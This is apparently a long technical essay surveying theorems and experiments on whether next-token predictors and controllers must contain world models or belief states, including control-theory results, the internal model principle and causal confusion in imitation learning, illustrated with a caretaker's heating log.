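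The results for shortest routes are weak evidence against the theory of causal states. Drivers in those data never make a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so a perfect predictor would give such turns a probability of zero and would also fail as a street map. The random routes are a fairer test. On those, the network almost never confused two different states, but it scored 0.50 on the compression test, which measures whether it treats equivalent routes alike. That test depends only on outputs, so a perfect predictor would pass it however wastefully it stored the past. The score therefore means that some of the network's forecasts were still wrong. The scoring is also strict, since a pair fails if even one continuation clears the 1% threshold after one route but not after the other.

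Teoh and colleagues found that training on the random routes had not converged after the single pass that Vafa and colleagues used. With six passes, their ordinary transformer reached the 65% already mentioned for compression, and 85% for routes with detours at three of every four turns. Some of the incoherence probably came from incomplete training, but a good deal remained after six passes.

A linear probe could identify the taxi's intersection 99% of the time from the activity of a network that failed half the compression tests. So a probe can read a state from a network's activity even when the network's predictions don't consistently reflect that state.

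The same contrast appeared in Othello. Two networks had scored about equally on earlier tests, but the one trained on artificial games did well on compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight large language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, and no model scored above 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Most had further training after pretraining, so their results are weaker evidence about the effects of training on prediction alone.

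### What next-token training would need in addition

Teoh et al. and Hu et al. both looked for training objectives that force a network to form a belief state. They use the term for any single internal vector from which one can compute the probabilities of the entire future. Such a vector is a sufficient statistic, but not necessarily a minimal one.

In the theorem of Teoh and colleagues, their two training objectives become two conditions on hₜ, the transformer's last-layer vector after t tokens:

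1. From hₜ one can compute the correct probabilities of the next token.
2. From hₜ and the next token one can compute hₜ₊₁.

Ordinary training optimizes only for the first condition. If both conditions hold, hₜ is a belief state, because it is enough to compute the probability of any continuation. One can read off the probability of the continuation's first token from hₜ, compute the vector that would follow that token, repeat to the end of the text, and multiply the probabilities.

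The two sequences ACA and BCB show what the second condition adds. Hu and colleagues' perfect predictor had the same vector after A as after B, but different vectors after AC and BC. This violates the second condition, because the same vector followed by the same token, C, would have to produce two different vectors. A network that meets both conditions must therefore have different vectors after A and B. A vector with room for the entire context would also meet both conditions, so the theorem doesn't require the vector to be small, and any compression comes from the network's limited width.

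The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues has the same guarantee for a different reason. One network reads the beginning of a text forwards, and another reads the end of it backwards. The system must use the two resulting vectors to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If it predicts perfectly, the forward vector determines the distribution over the whole rest of the text. This is because, given only that vector, one can draw the text's last token, feed it to the backward network, draw the token before it, and continue until the text is complete. In *Belief state transformers*, a talk on this work, Langford (2025) described the ability to form a compact belief state as new for transformers.

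These objectives can also help a network find information that the best next-token forecast requires but ordinary training misses. In one task, several paths lead out from a central point. The network reads a list of the connections and a goal, then has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Choosing the first step depends on tracing a path back from the goal, but after that each point has only one way onward, so the network need only look up the next connection. Transformers with ordinary training learned the later steps and guessed the first, so with five paths they succeeded at most one time in five. Hu and colleagues proved that what remained to be learned was at least as hard as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a problem on which gradient methods are known to do badly. The Belief State Transformer solved all three sizes of the task that they tried. The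 failure of ordinary training doesn't contradict the theory of causal states, because its theorems describe an optimal predictor, which would get the first step right.

The extra objective, which trains the last layer's vector to predict the next one, brought no such gain on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The model with ordinary training had the lowest log loss, which is what pretraining minimizes, and adding their objective raised it by about 0.04 bits per token. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

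### A count of heads and tails

Even a perfect belief state need not resemble anything in the world that produced the text. Gwern, a writer on AI, made this point in a comment on the post by Shai and colleagues, where a reader had asked what a "state" could be for language. Gwern thought the word was misleading because it suggests clockwork whose gear positions the predictor has to infer. That picture fits the toy processes only because there is nothing else to know about them.

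Gwern's example is a coin with an unknown bias. A predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails have come up. Three heads and a tail can occur in four different orders, and all four support the same forecast. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. The pair (3, 1) is a sufficient statistic, but it exists only in the predictor, since neither the coin nor its surroundings keep a count.

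Gwern suggested that the equivalent for a language model would be a very long list of inferred features of the text and its writer, such as that the writer speaks English, is a millennial, seems truthful and has made one typing error so far. Many of these features don't correspond to any particular object or arrangement of atoms, but they are still useful. A question about Tiananmen Square, for example, tends to get a different answer in English than in Mandarin.

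The belief state in the coin example still carries information about the coin, because the count fixes a posterior over the coin's bias. But the count changes with every toss while the bias stays the same, and two people who began watching the same coin at different times will have different counts.

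## Why do other theorems about controllers not carry over?

Several theorems about controllers have sounder proofs than the 1970 good regulator theorem, but most of them require the controller's actions to have effects, and a passive predictor's forecasts have none. These theorems might appeal to someone who wants to show that a language model must contain a model of the world, because they also concern the environment itself, whereas results on belief states start from prediction and concern the text.

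### When acts make no difference

In 2004 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a theorem on how much entropy a controller can remove for each bit it has about the system. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, introduces it with earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs dampen sounds without registering any of them. The headphones pick up the incoming sound and play its inverse, so what they play carries a lot of information about that sound. A regulator is *blind*, like the earplugs, if its acts are statistically independent of the state S. If Z is the state afterwards, the theorem is

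H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S; R).

The left side is the entropy that the regulator removes. B is the most that any blind regulator could remove, whatever the starting distribution. I(S; R) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the act reduces uncertainty about the state. A regulator that removes more than B must therefore choose acts that carry information about S. Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one also applies to mediocre regulators.

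In the post's example game, a computer picks a five-digit binary string at random and a player enters one too. If the strings match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees nothing can lower the entropy of the output only from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees two digits can lower it to about 4.6, and one who sees all five can lower it to 0. B is 1 bit in this game, because a blind player who always enters 11111 would remove 1 bit if the computer chose only between 11111 and 00000. A player who removes all 5 bits must therefore have at least 4 bits of information about the string. But having the information is not enough, since a player who sees the whole string and enters it with every digit flipped has 5 bits of information and removes no entropy.

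For a passive predictor, S and Z are the same text. The entropy removed and B are both zero, which leaves 0 ≤ I(S; R). This inequality holds for any system, including one that ignores the text.

The bound is informative if Z is the residue of predictive coding, the difference between the token and the guess. In the earlier example with two contexts, guessing the likelier token lowers the entropy from 0.993 bits to 0.610, and a blind guess can't lower it. The guesses must therefore carry at least 0.383 bits about the next token, and they actually carry 0.397. But log loss gives a similar bound without any theorem about control. The loss can't be lower than the entropy of the next token given the forecast, so the forecast must carry at least H(X) minus the loss. In both cases the information is about the next token, as expected for a predictor.

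Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. This removes the need for a probability distribution over states, so the result applies to a single run. Let W be a program for the world and R a program for the regulator. The measure of success compares the world's output when the regulator is on with its output when the regulator sends only zeros:

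Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on).

R is a good regulator if Δ is positive. The information that the two programs share is M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R), where K(W, R) is the length of the shortest program for both together. Ruffini treats shorter programs as more probable in advance and proves that, given the output, the probability of any particular pair is at most

C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. If a regulator makes the output 100 bits simpler, a pair that shares only 80 bits has a probability of at most C/2²⁰, or about C divided by a million.

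In the proof, the probability of a pair (W, R) given an output x is 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)), up to a constant factor. W can't be much shorter than K(output with R off), because W prints that output by itself when the regulator sends zeros. The exponent is therefore at most M − Δ − K(R), plus a constant.

A training text is the same whether a network predicts it well or outputs zeros, so Δ is zero. The network is therefore not a good regulator by Ruffini's definition, and the bound does not penalize a regulator and system that share no information.

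The journal version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), also describes regulation as making a stream of errors compressible, which suggests using the residue as the output again. The residue is the text when the predictor is off and may be much simpler when it is on, so Δ can be positive. But the residue and the predictor together are enough to rebuild the text, so Δ is at most about the length of the predictor. A network that had memorized the whole file would leave a residue of zeros and share a great deal of information with the file because it contained a copy, and the theorem doesn't distinguish that from a model of whatever the file describes.

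*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much one learns about an environment from knowing its best policy. A policy here assigns one act to each state. The environment has n states and m acts, each act leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and all possible sets of probabilities are equally likely in advance. For any non-constant reward that depends on the state, the best policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

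With three states and two acts, there are 2³ = 8 policies. Swapping the two acts' effects in one state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an eighth of the environments. Learning which policy is best therefore gives 3 bits of information about the environment, far less than a full description, which would take twelve separate probabilities. Even a policy that always takes the same act gives 3 bits, because an observer who knows it is optimal can rule out the environments where another policy would do better.

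This calculation requires a single best policy in almost every environment, with exceptions allowed only if their total probability is zero. Environments where acts have no effect are among the exceptions, because all policies tie there. A passive predictor is in such an environment, so the calculation does not cover it. Log loss also depends on both the text and the forecast, and the forecast is the predictor's act. Harwood and colleagues leave rewards that depend on acts to future work.

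### Predicting a sine wave

The internal model principle, a result from control engineering that Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is related to the good regulator theorem but more rigorous. The blog post *The Internal Model Principle* gives the usual statement, that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its surroundings, and warns that every word of it needs qualification. According to Ruffini's summary, the original result covers linear systems whose properties don't change over time. In such systems, a controller that drives its error to zero, and still does so after small changes in the system, must contain a copy of the process that generates the signal it tracks or the disturbance it cancels.

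Suppose a disturbance pushes a platform up and down in a sine wave, and the controller senses only how far the platform is from its proper place. Once control is perfect, the controller's input is zero, so the controller must itself be able to generate the wave that cancels the disturbance. The robustness requirement rules out controllers that work only because the system's parameters have exactly the right values.

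A language model in training doesn't meet these premises. Its forecasts don't feed back into the text, its input is the text, not its own error, and its loss can't reach zero on text that is partly unpredictable. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* says that the principle doesn't account for systems that keep updating their internal state from observations, and a language model does this with every token.

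Something similar is nevertheless true of exact prediction. Let x(t) = A sin(ωt + φ) be a sine wave measured at regular intervals, where ω is the angle it advances between measurements. Adding the formulas for sin(a + ω) and sin(a − ω) gives

x(t) = 2cos(ω) x(t−1) − x(t−2).

With twelve measurements per cycle, ω is 30° and 2cos(ω) is 1.732. After 0.5 and 0.866, the next value is 1.732 × 0.866 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose a predictor sees only the last two values and predicts the next one exactly for every amplitude A and phase φ. Any two consecutive values fit some sine wave of this frequency, so the formula determines all the predictor's outputs. Given 0 and then 1, it must predict 2cos(ω), from which an observer can calculate ω. The predictor therefore encodes ω, although it isn't regulating anything.

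This result depends on the short memory. A predictor that can look back twelve steps could simply copy x(t−12). That is also exact, but it works equally well for a square wave or anything else that repeats every twelve steps, so the rule doesn't reveal ω. Nor does a predictor for sine waves of many frequencies need to store any of them. It can calculate

2cos(ω) = [x(t−1) + x(t−3)] / x(t−2)

from the context whenever x(t−2) isn't zero. Attention gives a transformer access to the earlier values that both methods use.

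Even when a predictor contains ω, this number describes the signal, not its source. If x records the small swings of a pendulum, ω depends on the ratio of gravity to the pendulum's length. A longer pendulum under stronger gravity could produce an identical record.

Thobani objects that the internal model principle, like the 1970 theorem, defines "internal model" so permissively that the term applies to systems that don't use one. For example, a constant disturbance is generated by the rule x(t) = x(t−1), so a running total that stays the same while the error is zero counts as a copy of the generator. The PID controller that Kennaway offered as an example of control without a model has such a total. On Thobani's account, a real model makes predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent can use these representations to guide its behaviour. A sine predictor meets the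 first requirement because its output represents the next value of x, and a base model meets it because its forecast represents the next token. But neither needs to represent whatever produced the signal, and a passive predictor has no further behaviour for its forecast to guide.

*Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* presents the general version of the principle, which has conditions called feedback, regulation and observability. One reader of *The Internal Model Principle* wondered whether the theorem just assumes its conclusion. The author replied that this sounded about right, but that Wonham and his co-workers think real controllers naturally satisfy the assumptions. Even if they are right, that gives no reason to expect a predictor outside any feedback loop to satisfy the assumptions too.

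### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that doesn't require acts to have any effect. They treat an agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange acts and sensor readings in discrete steps. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of combinations that the two machines never leave once in it.

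The observer can then assign to each internal state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the group. Each belief is a list of possible environment states, without probabilities. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each sensor reading, the new list includes every state that someone reasoning from the old list would still consider possible. The new list may also include other states, which amounts to forgetting.

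A predictor can meet this definition. Suppose the text is 010101… and a predictor succeeds when its forecast is right. It remembers the last digit and forecasts the other one with certainty. "Last digit 0, next digit 1" always leads to "last digit 1, next digit 0", and vice versa, so the predictor is a good regulator. When its memory holds 0, an observer can interpret it as believing that the next digit is 1.

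A much simpler predictor is also a good regulator of any binary text, if success means a loss of at most one bit. It has one internal state and always gives each digit a probability of one half. The only belief attributed to it is that either digit may come next. Virgo and colleagues give a similar example of a trivial model, a doorstop whose attributed beliefs never change, however complicated its surroundings are. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in.

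A base model fits the theorem if its environment is a fixed training file that restarts when it ends, because nothing is then random. But the theorem requires success at every step, and log loss is an average, so the observer would have to choose a maximum loss per token that counts as success. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every network stays below some maximum over a finite file. Even an untrained network with random weights is therefore a good regulator if the observer sets the maximum high enough.

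The theorem supports an interpretation of the whole machine but implies nothing about its internal parts. Virgo and colleagues emphasize that the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the group of combinations, and that a different observer might assign different beliefs to the same machine. But they regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real features of the system. Trivial cases also satisfy the theorem, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has interesting patterns of this kind.

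### Reading probabilities from choices

*General agents contain world models* proves a stronger result, that an observer can work out how the environment behaves from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. To find this number, an observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot first presses a blue or a red button, then pushes the door ten times, closing it whenever it opens. Pressing blue meets the goal if the door opens at most k times, and pressing red meets it if the door opens more than k times.

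| k | Chance that blue wins | Chance that red wins | Better choice | Failure rate of someone who chooses correctly 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | red | 39% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red | 33% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red | 15% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | blue | 18% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | blue | 33% |

A competent robot switches from red to blue at k = 3, so the observer can estimate that the door opens on about three pushes in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate.

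The *failure rate* δ is the fraction by which an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The premise that carries the weight is a limit on δ for every goal with up to n stages, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals. The agent must also follow a deterministic policy and have at least two acts available. Its environment must be finite and fully visible to it, with fixed probabilities and a way to reach any state from any other. The error in the estimate of a probability P is then at most

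√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 1,001, this is about 0.02. The goals must be long, because a second theorem in the paper shows that an agent can be optimal for all goals about the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The paper criticizes the 1970 theorem for counting constant policies as models. Goals with two alternatives exclude constant policies. A robot that always pressed blue would succeed only 3% of the time at k = 0, although it could have succeeded 97% of the time.

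Log loss doesn't limit the failure rate in this way. A base model's training rewards it for matching how writers continue a passage, even when the prompt states a goal, for example by describing the door and the buttons and ending with "so the robot should press". Suppose that 60% of writers name the better button and 40% name the other. The forecast with the lowest possible loss gives the better button a probability of 0.6. If a program draws the answer from this forecast, its failure rates are those in the last column of the table. Further training on the same text won't reduce them, since any other forecast would have a higher loss.

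A program that always takes the most probable answer would choose correctly in this case. But people also make systematic mistakes. If 90% of writers name blue at k = 0, a perfect predictor will give blue a probability of 0.9. A program that draws its answer from this forecast fails 87% of the time, and one that takes the most probable answer fails 97% of the time. A worse predictor that gave each button a probability of one half would fail less often.

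A model that doesn't meet the premise may still have the information. The paper says its procedure can underestimate an agent that has learned how the world works but plans badly. The procedure can also succeed where the theorem gives no guarantee. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 acts. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

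Hardly any real agent could fully meet the premise. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers deterministic policies that use only the current state and the goal. It proves that, for any such policy that is not optimal and any failure rate below 100%, there is some sufficiently long goal where the policy does worse than that rate. The paper therefore tests an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as the chance that a push opens the door. If the failure rate is below one half on goals about that transition, the error in the agent's estimated probability is at most a term that shrinks as 1/n plus one that grows with δ. This approach suits a base model better, since it may have learned much more about some things than others. But the test compares the agent's behaviour with the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability. Low log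 loss also doesn't guarantee success on the goals for even one transition.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a fair coin for every choice would never have a failure rate above one half, but nothing could be learned from its choices. Someone who chooses correctly 60% of the time qualifies, because their failure rate never exceeds 40%, and the button they favour still changes at k = 3. A base model would therefore meet this premise if, for every goal in the test, a clear majority of the writers it imitates chose correctly. Whether it meets the premise depends on the writers, not on how well the model predicts them.

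Cifuentes also removes the requirement that the agent see the whole environment, but the goals still refer to the environment's real states. The probabilities can therefore be recovered from an optimal agent's choices even if all states look the same to it, because the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After the first choice it can even act at random. If the goals refer only to observations, Cifuentes notes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This applies to a base model, because log loss depends only on the text.

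### Bets on what comes next

The theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to prediction. The agent receives a history of observations and a description of a future event, and it bets for or against the event with a *report bit* that doesn't affect the environment. It then carries out a prescribed sequence of acts. Acts can't change recorded text, so only the bets matter there. The theorem assumes that the agent's average failure rate over many bets is low, so the agent may still do badly on a few.

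Simple bets reveal little, since an event with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.9 call for the same bet. Nayebi proves that such bets can't in general identify the probabilities, and therefore adds bets with a threshold. In these, the agent chooses between the event and a lottery with a known probability λ of winning. Watching where the agent switches from the event to the lottery reveals the probability. With K evenly spaced thresholds, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

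2δ + 1/(4K²),

where δ is now the average failure rate.

A good forecaster satisfies this premise. It can bet by choosing the event when its forecast probability is above λ and the lottery otherwise. For a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 leads to the wrong choice only when λ is between 0.7 and 0.9. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the failure rate is 2.4%. This average cannot exceed the forecast's divergence from the truth, which is 0.22 bits in the example. The same limit applies to events several tokens ahead if one adds up the expected divergences for each token. So bringing the log loss close to its minimum also makes the bets good. The writers' competence doesn't matter, because the bets are about what they write, not whether they succeed.

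For a base model, the theorem on thresholds implies that the probabilities of future text can be worked out from the model's bets. An observer can already read those probabilities directly from the model's forecasts, so the theorem adds nothing.

Nayebi's theorem on memory is more useful because it also covers imperfect predictors, whereas Wentworth's theorem on what a regulator has to store applies only to optimal regulators. For example, an event might have a probability of 0.9 after one context and 0.1 after another that ends in the same token. A predictor whose memory is the same after both must make the same bet, so it bets wrongly after one of them. A wrong bet succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%. Relative to the best bet's success rate, that is a failure rate of 89%, or 44% averaged over the two contexts. If at least 5% of the test cases were pairs like this that the predictor's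 memory did not distinguish, its overall failure rate would be at least 2.2%. A predictor with a lower failure rate must therefore distinguish most such pairs.

But "memory" here means everything from the past that the bets depend on. For a transformer this can include the record of every earlier token, so this theorem doesn't require a separate summary either. Nayebi also observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Log loss tests only distinctions between continuations of text, so it doesn't require a predictor to track the cause of a printer's fault if the log never records that cause.

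## What can a predictor learn from the records of a good regulator?

Many of the people who wrote a base model's training text were regulators, like the harbour pilot whose orders ended up in a transcript. How much a predictor can learn about the systems they controlled depends on what they wrote down. It also depends on how good they were at controlling them, because successful control removes some of the evidence about how a system works.

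### A heating log

Suppose that an unheated room would be at 0, 5 or 10 degrees, depending on the weather, each with probability 1/3. This outside warmth is the disturbance D, and since it acts on the room directly, it also serves as the state S. The heating adds R degrees, so the room's temperature is Z = D + R. A caretaker who wants 20 degrees checks the weather and sets R = 20 − D:

| Outside warmth D | Heating R | Room temperature Z |
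|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

The caretaker is a perfect regulator. H(Z) is zero, and R is a deterministic function of the state.

If the caretaker's log lists only Z, every entry is 20. A predictor that forecasts 20 with certainty has a log loss of zero and contains no information about the weather or the heating. If the log lists D and then R, the predictor has to learn the caretaker's rule, in which 20 follows 0, 15 follows 5 and 10 follows 10. By copying this regulator, it gains a "model" of the weather in the thin sense of the 1970 theorem.

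If the log lists only R, and each day's weather is independent of the day before, no forecast of the next entry can have an expected loss below log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. But each entry gives all 1.585 bits of information about D, because the caretaker keeps the room's temperature steady by using a different heating setting for each kind of weather.

Even a full log of D, R and Z does not reveal what the heating does. Consider the family of rules

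Z = 20 + k(D + R − 20).

The true rule has k = 1. If k were 0, the heating would have no effect, and if k were −1, turning it up would cool the room. On every day in the log, D + R is 20, so the bracket is zero and all the rules give 20 degrees. They differ only when D + R is not 20. For example, if the heating were at 10 on a day when D is 0, the room would be at 10 degrees with k = 1, 20 with k = 0, and 30 with k = −1. Even a much longer log would not help tell the rules apart, because R is always the same for a given D.

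### Friedman's thermostat

Economists call this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat. The American Prospect quotes a version by the economist Nick Rowe, in which a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver hold a steady speed on a hilly road. The passenger sees the pedal and the road go up and down while the speed stays the same, and could easily conclude that neither affects the speed. Watching the hills more closely wouldn't help, since the pedal moves in step with them.

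Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that this doesn't happen. The assumption, called Faithfulness, is roughly that there is no causation without correlation. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, showed that control systems violate it as a matter of course. He simulated a controller that senses only the variable it controls and changes its output at a rate proportional to the error. The controlled variable is the sum of this output and a disturbance. The correlations were:

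- 0.002 between the output and the controlled variable
- 0.043 between the disturbance and the controlled variable
- −0.999 between the output and the disturbance.

The first two pairs have a direct causal link but no detectable correlation. The last pair is almost perfectly correlated, although it is linked only indirectly, through the controlled variable. A predictor given a log of this controller's output could therefore recover the disturbance almost exactly, even though the controller has no sensor for it.

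A regulator's small errors break the pattern, but they are hard for a predictor to use. In Kennaway's simulation, the output plus the whole disturbance equals the controlled variable, so the correlation between that sum and the variable is 1. When he supposed an observer could measure only nine tenths of the disturbance's variance, the correlation fell to 0.13, because the unmeasured part was about seven times as large as the controller's errors.

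Experiments on a controlled system can also mislead. A candle next to a room thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, and someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a device in the furnace that detects candles. But Kennaway points out that interventions can expose a control system. If an experimenter pushes on a variable that should move and it barely does, something is probably holding it in place.

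*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns P(y|x), the probability of y when x happens to occur, and doing concerns P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if somebody makes x happen. In the caretaker's heating log, the room is at 20 degrees on every day when R is 10, so P(Z = 20 | R = 10) is 1, and a predictor minimizes its log loss on the log by learning this probability. But if somebody set the heating to 10 whatever the weather, the room would be at 10, 15 or 20 degrees with equal probability, so P(Z = 20 | do(R = 10)) is only 1/3.

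### When the demonstrator saw more

If the log omits D, the weather becomes a *confounder*, a hidden variable that affects both the act and what follows it. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) divides hidden confounders in imitation learning by whether the expert could see them. Those the expert could see, like the weather in the caretaker's case, are privileged information, and an imitator can sometimes infer them from the history. Suppose the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8 and changes to each of the other two kinds with probability 0.1. Yesterday's heating reveals yesterday's weather, so the uncertainty about today's setting falls from 1.585 bits to 0.92.

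Confounders the expert could not see act as noise in the demonstrations. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) gives the example of a driver who stays distracted through several encounters with traffic. The distraction affects both the situations and the driver's responses, and an imitator may mistake the resulting association for a rule of driving.

A predictor given only past settings will forecast that today's heating is the same as yesterday's. It will be right 80% of the time, even though the caretaker never consulted yesterday's setting. Mistaking something that merely accompanies an expert's act for its cause is called *causal confusion*, a term from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). In the paper's main example, a network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever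 the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it predicts the recorded driver very well but fails on the road. A network trained on video without the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from an earlier driving experiment in a video game, whose results de Haan and colleagues reproduce:

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
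|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same in the game Pong when they displayed the previous move on the screen. To fix this, they train a network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by trying out different subsets, neither of which a passive predictor can do.

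Later work has found many more cases, and each has so far needed its own remedy. The only general one is to consult the expert repeatedly, which takes a lot of effort. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers imitators that learn to repeat the expert's previous action, and offers a remedy that needs no interaction with the environment during training. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving programs that keep a stopped car stopped, and robots that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. It also describes a shortcut, copying part of the answer from the input, that solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data cannot remove it. Some researchers blame the change in inputs once the imitator starts to act, rather than causal confusion.

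A passive predictor is right to use the brake light, because the light predicts braking and ignoring it would raise the loss. But this weakens the one favourable result from the heating log. If the log also gave the boiler's display reading just before each entry for R, a predictor could copy the display and reach zero loss without learning that R = 20 − D.

### What a perfect predictor of the record must represent

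*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a theorem that gives a more general account of what such records contain. The paper distinguishes three kinds of model. An *environment model* predicts observations for any sequence of acts, an *agent model* predicts acts for any sequence of observations, and a *joint model* predicts the acts and observations that actually occur together. Each uses causal states, the smallest set of states that allows perfect prediction. A system trained to predict a complete log of acts and observations is learning the joint model.

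They prove that the joint model determines part of the environment model, namely the part about acts that the agent might really perform. If two histories share a joint state, every future sequence of acts and observations has the same probability after both. Dividing the probability of an act and an observation together by the probability of the act alone gives the probability of the observation given the act,

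p(o|a) = p(a, o) / p(a),

so the two histories also agree about how the environment responds. This works only if p(a) is above zero. For acts the agent never performs, the formula gives 0/0, and Baltieri and colleagues send all such questions to a single extra state that stands for "no answer". The restricted environment model therefore has at most one state more than the joint model. By the same argument with acts and observations exchanged, the joint model also determines how the agent responds to whatever the environment might really present.

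The restricted model can be much smaller than the full one. Suppose, as in their example, that the environment holds a hidden bit. One action redraws the bit with a fair coin and the other leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading. An agent that left the bit alone indefinitely could keep collecting evidence about it, so the full environment model needs infinitely many states. But the agent in their example always redraws the bit after leaving it alone once or twice. The joint model therefore has only five states, and a perfect predictor of this agent's log doesn't need to represent what a third reading of the same bit would imply.

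When D is 0, the caretaker can only choose R = 20. The question of what would happen at R = 10 is correctly assigned to the "no answer" state, because the log lacks the information to answer it. If the log omits D, though, R = 10 does appear in it, and the formula gives what to expect when we see the caretaker choose R = 10, not what would happen if we set R to 10 ourselves. The formula gives the effects of acts only if the log includes whatever guided them.

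### Slips, experiments and explanations

Few regulators are as reliable as the caretaker, and their failures are informative. Suppose that one day in a thousand the caretaker forgets the heating, leaves it at 10 when D is 0, and records a temperature of 10 degrees. This single entry rules out k = 0 and k = −1, and a perfect predictor must now correctly forecast the temperature after such a slip. But the pressure to learn this is weak, because a predictor that gave 10, 20 and 30 degrees equal probability on those days would lose only about 0.0016 bits a day on average.

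A slip could also be confounded if, for example, the heating was low because somebody had lit a fire. If the caretaker writes "forgot the heating, and the pipes nearly froze", the reader knows the low heating was a mistake, and ordinary text contains many such remarks. Text also describes deliberate experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that such data remain experimental even for a system that only reads them, just as a scientist's results do for someone who reads the paper.

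To test this, they trained a network to imitate an expert that experimented on systems of five variables. In each episode, the expert first set every variable in turn to a high or low value and observed what changed. It then received a target variable and chose the action that would raise that variable most. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions. In all 1,277 causal structures used for training, the fourth variable never influenced the fifth, even indirectly. In the test structures, the strongest influence on the fifth variable ran through the fourth.

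The trained network earned close to the best possible reward on these new structures when it could run its own experiments. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, five of them marked as relevant, it also learned to experiment on combinations the expert never tested in the training data.

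The network's success depended on experiments and varied training. Its performance fell sharply when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments or let it only watch the variables. Training had therefore taught it a method for finding causes, but it still had to act on each new system to learn the facts about it. It generalized less well with 428 training structures, and poorly with 195. The expert's log was also far better training data than ordinary text, since every episode contained a complete set of experiments.

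Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, on a game in which one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) determines the reward, but the player isn't told which. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the right answer was always colour or shape. The model could apply the method to texture, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. Performance on texture collapsed when the examples showed a player who stopped experimenting after finding the answer, probably because no example then showed a test of texture. The results are still direct evidence that a model trained only to predict text can pick up a strategy for experimenting.

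*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained 45 networks of about 4,000 parameters each on next-token prediction. The networks learned that two effects of one cause carry no further information about each other once the cause is known, and this held for sequences kept out of training. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that transformers can learn to answer questions at the level of imagining, given varied enough training data. For example, if the room was at 15 degrees with the heating at 10, how warm would it have been with the heating at 15? Answering requires inferring that D was 5 and keeping it fixed, which gives 20 degrees. But *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) cites benchmarks on which language models still struggle to plan long series of experiments.

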